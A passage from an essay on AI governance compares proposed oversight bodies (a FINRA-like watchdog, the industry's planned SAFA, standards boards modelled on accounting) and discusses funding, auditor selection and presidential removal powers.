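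Sources disagree about who would oversee the watchdog in the Treasury's version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a watchdog reporting to the SEC. Gadinis describes it as reporting to a Treasury official. The difference affects how many people a president would have to influence, since the SEC has several commissioners and the Treasury has one secretary. According to the Bloomberg report, it was also unclear who would fund the watchdog and how the SEC would handle privately held companies.

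The watchdog would also need a law before it could compel anyone. Congress legislated first in both securities and electricity. The SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and a 2005 law lets the federal energy regulator supervise a private body that writes reliability standards for the power grid. Fortune (2026) is therefore too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with such authority.

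### From FINRA to SAFA

The government's part of the plan stalled. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator but stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, according to reporting by The Information, summarised by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

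The three companies are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intended to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself.

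SAFA would lack the SEC oversight that limits the industry's influence over FINRA. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because of this oversight. The list of possible SAFA leaders also shows how few specialists have no ties to AI companies. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISSI, was discussed as a scientific adviser. Some people on the list had not been approached, so it is better evidence about the pool of candidates than about the final choice.

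SAFA would also be exposed to political pressure, even as a private body. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to limit their products. Austin notes that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who sits on the president's AI task force, is investigating several of the companies, and that Trump has threatened companies that try to slow AI development. SAFA could therefore end up depending on the president's permission as well as its founders' money, because the administration could tolerate the standards it likes and use antitrust law against the rest.

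### How accounting standard-setters left their funders

Gadinis proposes a written standard for AI developers and a corps of auditors to verify that each company has met it. He wants to avoid both a federal agency and a club of AI companies. Companies already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models, he argues, but nobody independent checks that they followed their own procedures.

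Gadinis takes the model from accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was run by the people whose work it governed. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over the appointment of the foundation's trustees. The trustees choose the standard-setters, so the monitoring board's influence is less direct than Gadinis suggests. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

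The separation is limited because large accounting firms have continued to contribute to the foundation. The American board, which has a similar structure, became more independent of its funders in 2002, when Congress replaced voluntary contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies. This fee is close to the permanent levy that the evidence on bank and drug regulators supports.

Both boards gave in to pressure during the financial crisis. In October 2008, when the European Commission was prepared to write its own exemption, the international board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses. In April 2009, the American board relaxed its guidance on valuing assets, three weeks after members of a House committee had threatened to legislate. No official lost a job in either case. Governments could refuse to use the boards' rules,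 and that power was enough to make the boards change them.

The SEC's refusal led the accountants to replace their own committee with a separate board because the SEC controlled access to American markets for companies that used their standards. To follow the same path, an AI standards board would need a comparable incentive, such as a state or the European Union accepting its certificate as evidence that a company had obeyed the law. Otherwise a company that disliked a standard could ignore it. The accountants also took 28 years to get from the first committee to the separate board.

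The table assumes that Gadinis's board would copy the accounting arrangements and that Thune's office would be an ordinary federal office.

| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Who can hold back findings | Who could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | President and Senate | President | Congress, or AI companies by law | Commissioners, under pressure from the president | Congress |
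| Sanders and Casar's department | President and Senate | President | Congress | The secretary | Congress |
| Thune's office | President or a secretary | President or a secretary | Congress | The administration | Congress |
| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Mostly AI companies | AI companies, while sharing is voluntary | Congress, or its members if they can leave |
| Gadinis's standards board | A foundation, with a veto for regulators | The foundation | The foundation, from fees or donations | Audited companies and their auditors | The foundation, though governments could make it irrelevant |

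### Separate money for standards, tools and tests

Nguyen and colleagues, who include former technical officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, accept that a body like FINRA could work, but they would split its funding. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Their example pairs RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

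This division addresses the problem at the Food and Drug Administration, where companies help negotiate the targets tied to their fees. AI companies would pay for tools but have no part in setting the pass mark. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that companies use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw a model after a bad result. That would remove much of companies' leverage over CAISI and its British counterpart.

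Neutral funding is hard to find, however. A legislature can cut government funding, and some of the largest private donors in AI safety made their fortunes in technology or have invested in AI companies. RAND is independent of the AI industry but earns most of its income from the federal government. Paying for the tools may also bring more influence than it appears to, because a standard is of little use without a tool to measure compliance. A neutral board could reduce the companies' influence by deciding which tools they must pay for.

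Secret findings would create another opening for interference. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, detailed findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They warn that without early limits, officials will classify more and more. Under their plan, CAISSI could have published a rating of a leading American model in 2026 without explaining how to misuse it.

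### Who hires the auditors

California has gone further than Congress in regulating the people who check AI companies. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess whether a company has the internal controls to comply with state law. The register may be more than two years away, although Gadinis wrote a week after the signing that California had "registered the inspectors".

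The governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency and can dismiss them, so the register has little formal independence. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because they would add a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. A register controls who may work as an auditor, but it does not by itself stop a company from choosing and paying the most lenient auditor on the list.

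Companies that sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence hire their own auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also has the companies meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under audit would help write them.

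The companies have since agreed dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that all six are to hire auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by that date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, and its auditor could start work before the minimum standards exist.

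A board committee is a better employer for an auditor than the managers whose work the auditor checks. American law has required something similar for listed companies' financial audits since the Enron scandal. But the law also requires companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and it created a public board to inspect the auditors, whereas the accord has no such inspector.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that stopped some factories from choosing their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to random checks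 of their work. These auditors became far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it cannot show how much difference it makes who pays the auditors. A factory's pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's safety. Even so, the accord could adopt the same arrangement without a new law if the six companies paid into one fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

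### Substitutes for for-cause protection

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss AI commissioners only for cause. He accepts that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still matter, presumably because breaking it would be embarrassing. The promise has the flood-plain problem, since the president who makes it is the one most tempted to break it. It also would not bind the next president. A formal regulation would be somewhat firmer. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive branch while it remained in force. A president could revoke such a regulation in a day, as Erdoğan did with the Turkish governor's five-year term, but would have to do so openly. Judges also might not enforce one after *Slaughter*.

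Congress can still protect a regulator's funding, ideally with the automatic transfer and guaranteed minimum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacks. Even then, the director could leave the money unspent, as Ibama's managers did in Brazil. If AI companies funded the regulator, they would gain a reason to lobby over the rate they paid and possibly over how the regulator spent the money.

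A duty to publish would be easier to enforce. American courts can order an agency to carry out a specific duty by a deadline, but they seldom tell it how to use its judgement. A law could require a testing body to publish a rating of every model within, say, 30 days of examining it. To stop CAISI's reports, the administration would then have had to break the law rather than just give an instruction. A president could still classify some findings, and companies would claim others were trade secrets, so the law would need to state the minimum that every public report must contain. A duty to publish also wouldn't make a timid agency run difficult tests.

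*Slaughter* does not apply to state officials, so states can still give their regulators protected terms or divide control over them. California's privacy regulator has a five-member board, with two members chosen by the governor and one each by the attorney general and the two houses of the legislature. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so no single politician can remove the whole board. Voters created the agency in 2020 through a ballot measure that guarantees it at least $10 million a year and lets legislators amend the law only to further its purpose. The agency is probably the best existing American template for an AI regulator. But California's economy and tax revenue depend heavily on the companies it would regulate, and Congress could override state AI laws. Mukunda notes that the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has led the campaign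 for Congress to do so.

Private bodies under public supervision are further from the president's control, but the law limits how far. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that wanted to block a model would probably need similar approval from a public agency, and the president could dismiss that agency's heads. The SEC, for example, appoints the board that inspects American auditors, and it dismissed the board's chair in June 2021. The next permanent chair left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign. Both departures came within about six months of a new president taking office. In May 2025 the House also voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

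*Slaughter* may leave room for one kind of federal body with for-cause removal protection, because the majority left open whether an office that only gathers information has executive power. Congress could therefore try giving this protection to a commission that tested AI models and published the results, while another agency decided whether to block the models. Without the power to force companies to hand over unreleased models, the commission could test only what they let it see, but a court might treat that power as executive.
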